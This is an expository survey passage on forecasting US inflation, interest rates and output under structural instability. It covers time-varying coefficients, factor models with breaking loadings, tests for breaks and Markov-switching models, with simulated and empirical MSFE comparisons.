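Korobilis forecast US inflation with 20 principal components from 115 monthly series, using data from 1959 to 2016 and evaluating the forecasts on the second half. The table shows the MSFE for consumer price inflation 12 months ahead, divided by the MSFE of a constant-coefficient model with two lags of inflation. The models forecast the change from the latest inflation rate in one version and inflation itself in the other.

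| Model | Forecasting the change | Forecasting the level |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing, 20 components | 0.714 | 0.768 |
| Constant coefficients, 20 components | 0.859 | 0.914 |
| Drifting coefficients, past inflation only | 1.224 | 0.587 |
| Structural breaks, past inflation only | 0.904 | 0.544 |

Message passing reduced the MSFE by 29% in the first version, but the same components with constant coefficients achieved about half of that gain. In the second version, two models that ignored all the other series forecast better than message passing. One possible reason is that a forecast of the change in inflation starts from the latest inflation rate, so it already adjusts to a location shift and drifting coefficients may add less. The gain was also smaller at short horizons, about 1% one month ahead in the first version.

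### Drift as a ridge regression

Goulet Coulombe keeps the random walk but avoids both the filter and the simulation. If the errors and steps are normally distributed, estimating the coefficient paths amounts to minimising

$$\sum_t\left(y_{t+1}-x_t'\beta_t\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_t\left\lVert\beta_t-\beta_{t-1}\right\rVert^2$$

The penalty λ is proportional to the error variance divided by the variance of the steps, so a large λ means little drift. To turn this into an ordinary ridge regression, Goulet Coulombe estimates the steps instead of the coefficients. For one predictor and four periods, the columns are

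$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ x_2 & x_2 & 0 & 0\\ x_3 & x_3 & x_3 & 0\\ x_4 & x_4 & x_4 & x_4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column's coefficient is the starting value, and the other columns' coefficients are the changes in periods 2, 3 and 4. In effect, the regression allows a structural break in every coefficient in every period but keeps the breaks small.

A direct solution for 100 predictors and 200 periods would require inverting a matrix with 20,000 rows. An equivalent formula needs only a 200 × 200 matrix. In the simplest version, each predictor's value in period s is multiplied by its value in period t, and the entry for s and t is the sum of these products times the smaller of s and t. λ is then added to the diagonal entries. Adding predictors doesn't make the matrix larger. With 300 periods and 100 predictors, estimation took about 12 seconds, including choosing λ by cross-validation.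 A standard Bayesian model with six predictors took more than eight minutes.

Goulet Coulombe tested the method on quarterly US data for 2003 to 2014, against a constant-coefficient model with two lags of the target. One model used two lags and two factors that summarised 248 series. Letting its coefficients drift reduced the one-quarter-ahead MSFE for the one-year Treasury rate by 59%, but improved forecasts of output growth and unemployment very little. A larger model with 20 variables was mostly worse than the alternatives, although one version reduced the one-year-ahead MSFE for the Treasury rate by 34%.

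This is strong evidence for one series over a short period. The test covers only 48 quarters, and US short-term interest rates were close to zero for about half of them. In addition, most of the success came from drift in a few coefficients, after the large data set had been condensed into factors.

### Lasso and boosting with local weights

A third family of methods estimates the coefficients separately at each date, giving nearby observations more weight. *Large Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (Kapetanios, Marcellino and Venditti, 2016) does this for large systems of equations with a formula that needs no simulation. *Time-varying Lasso* (Kapetanios and Zikes, 2018) adds a lasso penalty. The forecaster multiplies each observation's target and predictors by the square root of its weight, then runs a standard lasso. If the most recent observations had equal weight and the rest had none, this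 would be a rolling-window lasso.

Yousuf and Ng use boosting, which builds up the forecast in small steps:

1. Start from a weighted average of the target, and compute the errors it leaves.
2. Regress these errors on each predictor separately, using the same weights.
3. Pick the predictor that reduces the errors most, and add 10% of its estimated coefficient to the model.
4. Recompute the errors and repeat, up to 100 times, stopping when an information criterion indicates that further steps would overfit.

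If a single predictor has a local coefficient of 0.8, its coefficient in the model reaches 0.52 after ten steps. Stopping early therefore shrinks the coefficients and leaves out predictors that were never selected at any step. The local constant version treats each coefficient as fixed within the weighted stretch of data, while the local linear version also estimates its trend. Yousuf and Ng choose the stretch length that gave the best recent forecasts.

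They simulated 200 periods with 303 candidate predictors. The table gives each method's MSFE divided by the MSFE of boosting with constant coefficients on the full sample.

| What changes | Rolling window of 40 | Local constant | Local linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.92 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Only the error variance | 1.42 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Slow random-walk drift | 1.62 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fast random-walk drift | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
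| Abrupt break after period 50 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Abrupt break after period 150 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

A short fixed window makes forecasts less accurate with so many candidate predictors, even when the coefficients drift slowly. Choosing the window from the data avoids most of that loss in accuracy. In many cases, the gains were noticeably smaller when the simulated data had heavier tails, partly because noisy forecast errors make it harder to choose a good window.

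Yousuf and Ng then forecast eight US series, including industrial production, employment and consumer prices, from 123 monthly series and their lags. Over more than 47 years, allowing for drift improved the forecasts substantially, and the gains grew with the forecast horizon. For most series, models that used only the target's own past gained little or nothing from drift. That agrees with Stock and Watson's early results, so the success of small drifting models in Korobilis's second version may be specific to inflation.

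### How certain are the estimated paths?

Bodelet, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Inference for High-dimensional Time Series* that small drifts add up when many coefficients drift. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and each drifting coefficient changes by 0.05 between the middle and the edge of the weighted window. Using the middle values at the edge then adds 0.0125 to the squared error if five coefficients drift, and 0.25 if 100 do. A window short enough to avoid this may contain far fewer observations than predictors.

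They therefore assume that only a few predictors matter at any one time, but allow that set to change. In one simulation with 400 periods, ten predictors mattered at different times, with at most two active at once. Their local lasso wrongly included an average of three or four predictors at each date. An alternative that keeps or drops each predictor for the whole sample wrongly included between 32 and 68.

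Even under this assumption, the error shrinks slowly. For a fixed number of predictors, it falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample length, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The best window grows with the two-thirds power of the sample length, the same rate that Inoue and colleagues found for small models.

Bodelet and colleagues also construct confidence intervals for individual coefficients. The lasso pulls its estimates towards zero. To correct for this, they regress the predictor of interest on all the others with a second local lasso, and use the unexplained part to adjust the estimate. With 400 simulated periods, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 66% and 98% of the time, depending on the coefficient, the date and the number of predictors. With 1,600 periods, which would be 133 years of monthly data, the range was 88% to 98%.

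They applied the method to US inflation, using 249 regressors and 785 months of data. The effect of unemployment on inflation a year later was negative in the late 1960s and around 1980, weakened from the mid-1980s, and turned positive around the pandemic. Such paths can be hard to interpret. Unemployment jumped in 2020 and inflation surged a year later, so the positive coefficient may reflect one unusual sequence of events instead of a new relationship that forecasters could rely on.

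The estimate for any past date also uses data from after that date. A forecaster needs the coefficients at the end of the sample, where only earlier data exist, and the error bounds do not cover that point.

### Can gradual drift follow an abrupt break?

Models that assume gradual drift adapt slowly to a structural break. In the earlier exponential-weight examples, the forecast takes 7 or 35 periods to close half the gap after a sudden shift, depending on the assumed drift. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) therefore recommend drifting coefficients for gradual instability and change-point methods for abrupt changes.

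The squared penalty in the ridge version is part of the reason. A single jump of 1 adds λ to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1λ, so the estimates spread a break over many periods. Goulet Coulombe studied Canadian monetary policy from 1976 to 2015 and found no sign of a sudden change around 1992, just after the country adopted inflation targeting. But his method would have smoothed out any such change.

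One remedy is to penalise the absolute size of the steps, so that one jump is penalised as much as ten small steps that add up to it. Callot and Kristensen, in *Vector Autoregressions with Parsimoniously Time-Varying Parameters and an Application to Monetary Policy*, assume that many steps are exactly zero and estimate the rest with a lasso, so a coefficient can stay constant for years and then jump. The software described in *dsp* (2026) instead lets the typical size of each coefficient's steps change over time, so long periods of little movement can alternate with short periods of large movement. Goulet Coulombe has also proposed random forests for such cases, and other models switch between recurring regimes.

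Yousuf and Ng's simulations suggest that smooth methods can adapt to an abrupt break once it is some way in the past. Fifty periods after such a break, local linear boosting had an MSFE 47% below that of the constant model. Yousuf and Ng did not test a break five or ten periods before the forecast, when any method would have little data to distinguish a jump from noise.

### Does shrinkage leave any drift?

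With many predictors, the penalty that prevents overfitting can also remove drift from the estimated coefficients. Goulet Coulombe concludes that a large model tuned to forecast well is unlikely to show much time variation. A nearly flat estimated path is therefore weak evidence that a coefficient was stable, because the penalty would also have flattened the path of a moderately unstable one.

However, a coefficient may still be drifting even if allowing for drift improves the fit only slightly. In a simulated example in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a constant coefficient explains 66.9% of the variance. With almost no penalty, the estimated path fits the noise and explains 99.5%. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the path explains 69.6%, uses the equivalent of 14 parameters out of a possible 499, and follows the true path.

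The forecaster can also limit the drift to the coefficients where it matters most. If the penalty allows a total squared change of 1, 100 coefficients can each move by 0.1, or four can each move by 0.5 while the other 96 stay fixed. Goulet Coulombe's sparse version selects which coefficients to hold constant. In another version, the coefficients move together, driven by a few common factors. In his simulations, the sparse version usually brought small gains. The common-factor version sometimes brought large gains when all the coefficients varied, but it was less reliable when the data were noisy.

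More shrinkage may even improve forecasts. When Goulet Coulombe averaged each drifting forecast equally with its constant-coefficient counterpart, inflation forecasts at longer horizons improved considerably. After averaging, drifting models based on past inflation alone had an MSFE about 28% below the constant benchmark's. He suggests that estimates at the end of the sample are especially noisy, and that cross-validation tends to choose too much drift for forecasts several quarters ahead.

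### Changing coefficients or changing volatility?

In 2001 Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent reported that the dynamics of US inflation had drifted since the Second World War. Christopher Sims objected that they had held the error variance constant, so periods of large shocks could have shown up as changes in the coefficients. Cogley and Sargent allowed the variance to change in a 2005 paper and still found drift.

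The Kalman gain shows how the mistake arises. Suppose x is 1 and the coefficient's variance is 0.05 before the next observation. If the forecaster assumes an error variance of 1, a forecast error of 3 moves the coefficient by 0.14. If the true error variance has risen to 9, an error of 3 is ordinary and should move the coefficient by only 0.017. A few volatile months could therefore produce what looks like a substantial drift in the coefficient.

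The usual solution is to model changes in both the coefficients and the error variance. Goulet Coulombe first estimates the coefficient paths assuming a constant error variance, then fits a volatility model to the errors, and finally re-estimates the paths with less weight on volatile periods. The second estimation also lets each coefficient drift at its own rate, based on its average squared change from one period to the next in the first.

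Forecast accuracy also helps distinguish changes in coefficients from changes in volatility. When only the error variance changed in Yousuf and Ng's simulations, local estimates were 8% to 16% less accurate than constant ones. If local estimates consistently improve point forecasts, the improvement is therefore hard to explain by volatility alone. Yousuf and Ng argue on this basis that the Great Moderation, the fall in US economic volatility from the mid-1980s, also involved changes in the coefficients.

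A flexible volatility model could also make the opposite mistake and treat a change in a predictor's slope as a rise in volatility. If the predictor averages zero, an unmodelled change in its slope makes the forecast errors larger without pushing them to one side. The model's forecast ranges might then be about right on average even though its central forecasts are poor. In Korobilis's first comparison, a model with no predictors but a drifting level and changing volatility had an MSFE 31% above the benchmark's for consumer prices 12 months ahead. Yet its density forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher average probability density than the benchmark's did.

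## Do common factors protect a forecast from instability?

Common factors protect a forecast well against changes that affect predictors separately. They protect it less well when many predictors change together, and not at all when the target starts to respond differently to the factors. US evidence supports estimating the factors from a long span of data and the forecasting equation from a shorter one.

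### A forecast in two steps

The forecaster first condenses the N predictors into a few factors, then regresses the target on them. With a single factor f, the two equations are

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{it}, \qquad y_{t+1} = a + b f_t + u_{t+1}$$

where λ_i is predictor i's loading and e_it is the part of the predictor that the factor doesn't explain. Principal components give the most weight to the predictors with the largest loadings.

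With 130 predictors and four factors, the second equation has five coefficients instead of 131. Forty months of data after a structural break are enough for least squares to re-estimate five coefficients, but not 131. The first equation has 520 loadings, but each month also adds 130 observations and only four factor values to estimate.

### Where the change can occur

Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, separate changes in the loadings from changes in how the factors evolve. Suppose the target is one of the series in the data set, and next period's factor equals φ times the current one plus noise. The best forecast h periods ahead is then the current factor times λ_iφ^h, where λ_i is the target's loading. If φ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the coefficient four quarters ahead falls from 0.66λ_i to 0.13λ_i. The forecaster can still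 estimate the factor because the loadings have not changed, but the old forecasting equation now overstates the factor's coefficient about fivefold.

Changes in the other series' loadings don't change the correct forecasting equation, but they can distort the estimate of the factor. The forecasting equation can also change by itself, for example if the target's own loading shifts or if a new survey method alters the part of the target that the factors don't explain. Stock and Watson use these differences to identify what changed. If a series has a stable loading but an unstable forecasting coefficient on the factor, the factor's dynamics have probably changed.

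### Why independent changes average out

Take the simplest estimate of a single factor, the plain average of the predictors. If predictor i's loading has moved by d_it since the start of the sample, the average is

$$\bar x_t = (\bar\lambda + \bar d_t) f_t + \bar e_t$$

Suppose 100 loadings average 1, and each shifts independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average loading then typically shifts by only 0.05, so the estimated factor is off by about 5%. If all 100 loadings rose by 0.5 together, the estimated factor would be off by 50%.

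Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability*, prove that principal components benefit from the same averaging. If each loading follows its own random walk, the estimated factors still converge to the true ones as long as the steps shrink faster than 1/√T. An earlier proof had required 1/T. With 200 periods and constants of 1, the two limits are 0.071 and 0.005. In a large sample, a test with observed factors would almost certainly detect drift near the larger limit, so a forecaster could reject the stability of most loadings and still estimate the factors well. Principal components tolerate a common break much less, because the number of series that shift together can grow no faster than √N.

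Bates and colleagues also ran simulations with loading changes about as large as those in US data. The table shows results for 200 quarters, 200 series and five persistent factors. It compares forecasts that use estimated factors with forecasts that use the true ones, and a score of 1 means they are identical. In the middle column, the forecaster chooses the number of factors with an information criterion, which adds a factor only if the factor improves the fit enough.

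| Change in the loadings | Score, number of factors known | Score, number estimated | Average number estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| Common break in a quarter of the series | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5.3 |
| Common break in half of the series | 0.95 | 0.97 | 5.6 |
| Independent random walks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 8.9 |
| Independent noise every quarter | 0.85 | 0.19 | 2.5 |

Forecasts were much worse with too few factors, but only slightly worse with too many. The result in the last row is partly due to the design, since Bates and colleagues set the amount of noise using a simulation with less persistent factors. More importantly, the relation between the target and the true factors never changed in any of these simulations, and the common break always came halfway through the sample. The scores therefore measure how well the factors can be estimated despite instability, and provide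 little evidence about forecasts soon after a break.

### How one factor comes to look like two

Now suppose every loading changes at date τ, from λ_i to μ_i. Split the factor into two series. The first, g₁, equals f up to τ and zero afterwards. The second, g₂, equals zero up to τ and f afterwards. Then in every period

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i g_{1t} + \mu_i g_{2t} + e_{it}$$

If the true model has one factor and a break in its loadings, a model with two factors and constant loadings fits the data exactly as well. *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models* (Breitung and Eickmeier, 2011) shows that such breaks severely inflate the number of factors that the usual criteria select. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) puts the apparent number between r and 2r when there are r true factors.

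The number doesn't always rise. If every loading changes by the same multiple c, a single factor that equals f before the break and cf afterwards is enough. Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in High Dimensional Factor Models*, decompose any break into a rotation of this kind and a shift at right angles to the old loadings. For one factor, write μ_i = cλ_i + w_i, where the w's are uncorrelated with the λ's in the sense that the sum of λ_iw_i is zero. Then

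$$x_{it} = \lambda_i (g_{1t} + c\,g_{2t}) + w_i g_{2t} + e_{it}$$

The rotation rescales the old factor, and the shift creates a new one.

This decomposition helps explain why too few factors can be worse than too many. Soon after a break, the first principal component still uses roughly the old loadings as weights, so it now measures cf instead of f. If c is 0.5 and the target's response to f is still 1, a forecast from this component alone is half as large as it should be, which adds a quarter of the factor's variance to the MSFE. Adding the second component with a coefficient of 0.5 would correct the forecast. But g₂ is zero before the break, so the forecaster has to estimate that coefficient using only data from the new regime.

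Massacci (2019), in *Unstable Diffusion Indexes*, emphasises that the extra factors add estimation noise without new information about the economy. If four factors become eight, the forecasting equation needs four more coefficients, all estimated mainly from data after the break.

Estimating the number of factors correctly requires much more stability than estimating the factors themselves. Boldea and Hall apply Bates and colleagues' limits to a standard US data set of about 130 monthly series. If the unknown constants in these limits are 1, about 11 series can shift together without slowing the convergence of the estimated factors, but if more than about one does, the estimated number of factors may be wrong.

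### The US data around 1984

Stock and Watson studied 144 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2006, allowing for one break at the start of 1984, near the beginning of the Great Moderation. They estimated the factors from 109 of the series, leaving out those that were sums of others. Tests at the 5% level rejected constant factor loadings for 41% of the series, but rejected constant four-quarter-ahead forecasting equations for 84%. GDP growth, core consumer inflation and the federal funds rate all had stable loadings and unstable forecasting equations, which suggests that the factors' dynamics changed.

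Part of the gap between 41% and 84% may come from the tests. The forecasting equations had nine coefficients, while the loading tests had four. The forecasting equations also had overlapping four-quarter targets, which make the errors persistent. Gupta and Seo's simulations, described earlier, suggest that tests with this many coefficients can reject stability too often.

Stock and Watson also checked whether factors from the full sample could reproduce those from each half. They used squared canonical correlations, which equal 1 when one set of factors can exactly reproduce a combination from the other. With four factors for the full sample and three for each half, the lowest value was 0.91. With only three full-sample factors, they captured almost none of one pre-1984 factor, with a value of 0.03. Three factors in each regime and four overall is the pattern that follows algebraically when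 a break only partly changes the loadings. This result is consistent with both sides of the argument, because full-sample estimation still recovered the factors despite the break, but the forecaster needed one more factor.

### Testing for a break in the loadings

Breitung and Eickmeier's tests regress one series on the estimated factors and check whether its loadings changed. Of their three versions, the Lagrange multiplier test did best in simulations. However, these tests can miss a large common break, because principal components turn it into extra factors with constant loadings, and a regression that includes those factors shows no break. Boldea and Hall report that the tests can therefore lose power as the break grows. Stock and Watson's loading tests also used full-sample factors, so their figure of 41% could be too low.

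Later tests look for the break in the estimated factors. In the one-factor example, g₁ varies before the break and is zero afterwards, while g₂ is zero before the break and varies afterwards. Han and Inoue (2015), in *Tests for parameter instability in dynamic factor models*, therefore compare the average squares and cross-products of the estimated factors before and after a possible break date. With 130 series and four factors, the test compares ten averages instead of 520 loadings.

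Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo proposed a simpler test in 2014. They regress the first estimated factor on the others and check whether the coefficients changed. According to Boldea and Hall, neither test is always more powerful when the break creates extra factors, but Han and Inoue's is more powerful when it doesn't. For example, Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo's test has little power against a pure rotation because it uses only part of the information in the squares and cross-products. More recent tests by Baltagi, Kao and Wang extend Han and Inoue's idea to several breaks.

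These tests can also indicate a break in the loadings when something else has changed. If the true factor becomes half as volatile, its average square falls just as it would if every loading had halved. According to Rabobank's *Backcasting the US economy with dynamic factor models*, Stock and Watson warned in 2016 that changes in error variances or in the factors' dynamics can affect the results. Tests that span 1984 are particularly prone to this problem.

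For a forecaster, the forecasting equation matters as much as the loadings. Corradi and Swanson's 2014 test covers both by comparing the covariance between the target and the estimated factors in the full sample and in a rolling window, but a rejection doesn't show which part of the model changed. Massacci first estimates the factors while allowing for a break in the loadings, then tests the forecasting equation separately. This procedure detected a break in the early 1980s for the extra returns that investors earn on longer-term US bonds, and stable forecasting equations for most of the period afterward, with some differences between maturities.

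### The best window depends on both break dates

Massacci and Kapetanios (2021), in *Forecasting in Factor Augmented Regressions under Structural Change*, study a forecaster who ignores the break in the loadings. They estimate a single factor as the plain average of the predictors, because this works even with few periods after a break. If the average loading changes from A to B, the estimated factor changes scale, from Af to Bf. This does no harm if the estimation window starts after the loading break, since the forecasting coefficient adjusts to the new scale. If a share π of the window comes before the break and the target's true response to the factor is always b, least squares leads the forecaster to use a response of about

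$$b\,\frac{B\left[\pi A + (1-\pi)B\right]}{\pi A^2 + (1-\pi)B^2}$$

With A = 2.5, B = 1 and the break halfway through the window, this is 0.48b, so the forecast is about half as large as it should be. The formula in Massacci and Kapetanios's paper weights the two regimes by length alone and would give 0.70b. Their simulated errors match the 0.48b figure.

Their simulations have 100 predictors, 200 observations and a noise variance of 1. The table shows the MSFE when the target's response to the factor falls from 2 to 1. Where the loadings also change, their average falls from about 2.5 to 1. The post-break window starts at the break in the forecasting equation, and the rolling window covers the last 50 periods.

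| Break in forecasting equation | Break in loadings | Post-break window | Expanding window | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 100 | None | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Period 190 | None | 1.22 | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| Period 100 | Period 100 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Period 100 | Period 190 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Period 190 | Period 100 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Period 190 | Period 190 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

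The post-break window is best when only the forecasting equation changes. It does badly when the loadings break later, because the window then mixes two scales of the factor. The expanding window does well in the last three rows largely by luck, because two errors offset each other. The target responded more strongly to the factor in the old data, which raises the estimated coefficient, but the factor's scale was also larger in those years, which lowers it.

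That luck disappeared when the average loading instead rose from about −0.5 to 1 and both breaks came at period 190. The expanding window then had an MSFE of 22.3, compared with 1.22 for the post-break window. Such a change of sign is especially damaging to a plain average. Massacci and Kapetanios leave the comparison with principal components to future work.

### How much do forecasts improve?

Stock and Watson compared three ways of handling the 1984 break. Estimating the factors on the full sample but the forecasting coefficients separately for each period reduced the mean squared error by an average of 9% before 1984 and 25% afterwards, compared with estimating both on the full sample. Estimating the factors separately as well raised the error by 1% in the earlier period and 7% in the later one. The table shows results for four of the series in the later period.

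| Series | Change in error from splitting the coefficients | Further change from splitting the factors |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −31% | +17% |
| Consumer price inflation | −30% | +2% |
| Federal funds rate | −34% | +3% |
| M1 money supply | −6% | −16% |

Most series favoured full-sample factors, but M1 did not. These figures measure how well the equations fit the data Stock and Watson used to estimate them. Fitting nine coefficients to 92 quarters will reduce the error even if nothing has changed, so some of the 25% gain would disappear in real forecasts. The comparison between factors is less vulnerable to this problem, and the finding held when they used the same number of factors in every sample. The gain from splitting the coefficients probably also varies by target. In Goulet Coulombe's out-of-sample tests, letting the factor coefficients drift helped far more with the one-year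 Treasury rate than with output growth.

Recent work adapts both steps to breaks in the loadings. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) rewrites r factors with one loading break as 2r factors without a break, so that its tests allow for such breaks. It includes an application to euro-area data. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) estimates the factors behind the shared errors of many forecasts, giving observations after a known break a weight of 1 and earlier ones a weight of γ. Setting γ to 1 weights the full sample equally, setting it to 0 discards the data from before the break, and values in between keep the earlier data at a reduced weight.

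## What can earlier regimes and other series reveal about a new regime?

Earlier regimes can help make up for the lack of data on a new regime if the economy has returned to one of them, or if past breaks show how far coefficients usually move. If a break affects many series, examining them together can reveal it within months, while detecting it from a single series might take years. Both kinds of evidence are weakest for a regime without precedent, such as the pandemic.

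### Regimes that come back

In 1989 James Hamilton proposed a model in which the economy moves between a few states, such as recession and expansion, each with its own parameters. Nobody observes the state directly. Song and Woźniak explain in *Markov Switching* that the probability of each state next period depends only on the current state. These models are therefore called Markov-switching models, and their states are regimes that can recur.

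The forecaster infers the state with a filter that repeats two steps. Let w be the probability of a recession, p_R the probability that a recession continues for another quarter, and p_E the same probability for an expansion. The forecaster first predicts the state, then uses Bayes' rule to update the prediction when the new figure y arrives:

$$w_{t|t-1} = p_R\,w_{t-1} + (1-p_E)(1-w_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = \frac{w_{t|t-1}f_R(y_t)}{w_{t|t-1}f_R(y_t) + (1-w_{t|t-1})f_E(y_t)}$$

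Here f_R and f_E measure how likely the new figure would be in a recession and in an expansion. A replication of Hamilton's model of US output in *Markov switching autoregression models*, a guide to the statsmodels statistics library, gives an average length of 4.1 quarters for recessions and 10.4 for expansions, which implies that p_R is about 0.75 and p_E about 0.90.

Suppose quarterly growth averages −0.5% in recessions and 1% in expansions, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in both. Each quarter, a recession has a 75% chance of continuing and an expansion has a 10% chance of turning into a recession. If the probability of a recession was 10% last quarter, the probability for this quarter, before its growth is known, is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 16.5%. Growth is then −1%, which is about 6.5 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. This raises the probability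 of a recession this quarter to 56%, and the growth forecast for next quarter is 0.3%, down from 0.75% for this one. A second quarter of −1% would raise the probability to 85%.

The forecaster did not re-estimate any coefficients in this example. A model with 100 predictors would have 100 coefficients per state, but the forecaster would still need to update only one probability after a switch. This is the main advantage of recurrence when N is large.

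In a threshold model, an observed variable determines the state. For example, one set of coefficients might apply when unemployment is above 6% and another when it is below. The forecaster doesn't need a filter to infer the state, but has to choose the variable and estimate the threshold. Lee and colleagues' lasso can estimate the threshold with many predictors if the threshold variable replaces time, as when they split countries by initial income.

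### Estimating the states with many variables

Forecasters often estimate Markov-switching models by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the states and fitting the coefficients. In the first step, the forecaster uses the current coefficients to calculate the probability that each month belongs to each state. In the second, the forecaster fits one regression per state, using these probabilities as weights. With many predictors, each regression can be a lasso, which for state k minimises

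$$\sum_t w_{kt}\left(y_{t+1}-x_t'\beta_k\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_{kj}|$$

A month with a 70% probability of recession gets a weight of 0.7 in the recession regression and 0.3 in the other. The forecaster uses the resulting coefficients to update the probabilities, then repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

*Estimating high-dimensional Markov-switching VARs* (2021) applies a penalised EM algorithm to vector autoregressions (VARs), in which each series depends on the past of all the others. According to the paper, the fit, after allowing for the penalty, still never worsens from one round to the next. *Estimation of High-Dimensional Markov-Switching VAR Models with an Approximate EM Algorithm* (Li, Safikhani and Shojaie, 2022) simplifies the calculations and proves that its estimates converge to the true values in high dimensions.

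EM improves the fit in each round but may not find the best solution, because the likelihood can have several peaks. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, found this problem even in Hamilton's small model. With revised data, Boldin obtained estimates similar to Hamilton's only by using the same years, 1952–1984, and particular starting values. Two other peaks fitted the data better, but neither divided the years into recessions and expansions. Forecasters have even more reason to try many starting values when a model has hundreds of coefficients per state.

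Factor models reduce the number of coefficients, but they can hide the states, because a change in the loadings can look like extra factors. *Modelling Large Dimensional Datasets with Markov Switching Factor Models* (2022) starts from principal components and then uses EM to estimate separate loadings for each state. When two states were fitted to simulated data with only one, the algorithm correctly gave one state a probability of 97% throughout. In another simulation, the algorithm started from four principal components, enough for both states' factors, but gave too much probability to the more common state and found no evidence of switching.

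### The cost of splitting the sample

Each extra state leaves fewer observations for the others. In the earlier example of 440 months and five signals among 100 candidates, a state that accounts for a sixth of the sample would have 73 months. By the rough lasso formula, the squared estimation error for that state's coefficients is about 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the 40 months since a break and 0.05 for all 440 months. If the coefficients differ little between states, a forecaster would do better to ignore the states. These figures assume that the forecaster knows which months belong to which state.

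Estimates of the transition probabilities rely on even less information, because their precision depends on the number of switches. A sample with six recessions contains six moves from expansion to recession, however many months or predictors it has, so the estimated probability of such a move has a standard error of about 40% of the estimate.

The assumption that regimes recur may also be wrong. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, point out that when regimes do recur, assuming so makes estimates more precise because the model has fewer parameters. If they do not, the assumption leaves the estimates wrong however much data the forecaster collects.

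### Recognising a recession from its components

A state can be easier to recognise when many series share it. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (Qin and Qu, 2026) compares fitting a Hamilton-type model to total US GDP growth with fitting it to 30 components of GDP at once. For 1972 to 2019, the model of total GDP essentially missed the 2001 recession. The model of the components identified every recession listed by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and dated the turning points more sharply.

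The gain comes from weighting the series differently. If a recession lowers series i by δ_i and its error variance is σ_i², the filter multiplies any movement in that series by δ_i/σ_i². If a recession lowers each of two series by 2, and their variances are 1 and 10, their weights are 2 and 0.2. Adding the series together before filtering would force equal weights. The squared signal divided by the noise variance is 4/1 + 4/10 = 4.4 with separate series and 16/11 ≈ 1.5 with their sum. In Qin and Qu's simulation of this case, with known parameters, using the separate series reduced the mean squared error of the recession probability by 46%.

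In simulations based on the GDP components, with 190 quarters and all parameters estimated, using separate series reduced the error by 33% with ten series and by 65% with 20. Applied to 94 US series on output, employment and hours, the method gave recession probabilities that were almost always close to zero or one. The estimated starts of recessions matched the NBER's dates or came up to three quarters late, while the ends usually matched exactly. These probabilities use data from the whole sample, so a forecaster would have been less certain at the time.

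The model also assumes that the errors of different series are independent within each state, which probably makes the probabilities too extreme. If 94 equally informative series had errors with a correlation of 0.3, they would carry only about as much information as three independent series. Another assumption is that all the series switch at the same time. Forecasters often rely on leading indicators, such as share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, but Qin and Qu warn that this assumption fails when the data combine such indicators with series that move with the economy.

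### Drawing the next regime from a common distribution

Past regimes can be informative even if none of them ever returns. Pesaran and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2006, treat each regime's coefficients as a draw from a common distribution:

$$\beta_j \sim N(b_0, B_0)$$

Here b₀ is the average across regimes and B₀ measures how much the regimes differ. The error variances share a separate distribution. The model is called hierarchical because the forecaster estimates these distributions from the data.

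The model changes forecasts in two ways. First, it pulls the estimates for a short regime towards the average of all regimes. For a model of a single mean, with m observations in the current regime and an error variance of s², the estimate gives the regime's own average a weight of

$$k = \frac{B_0}{B_0 + s^2/m}$$

and b₀ gets the rest. If the regimes have been similar, B₀ is small and the pull is strong.

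Second, the forecast allows for future breaks. Suppose the current mean is 5, regime means average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and each month has a 2% chance of a break. The probability of no break is 79% over a year but only 30% over five years. The five-year forecast is therefore about 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3, or 3.6. If the monthly noise has a standard deviation of 1, the five-year forecast error has a standard deviation of about 2.2. A forecaster who knows the current mean and rules out breaks would put it at 1.

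Pesaran and colleagues applied the method to the US three-month Treasury bill rate, using a model in which each month's rate depends on the previous month's. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and then forecast the next 60 months. The square root of their MSFE was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model estimated on the full sample, 2.00 for a five-year rolling window and 2.04 with down-weighting. All 60 forecasts were made in December 1997, so the result depends heavily on one episode, the sharp fall in interest rates after 2000.

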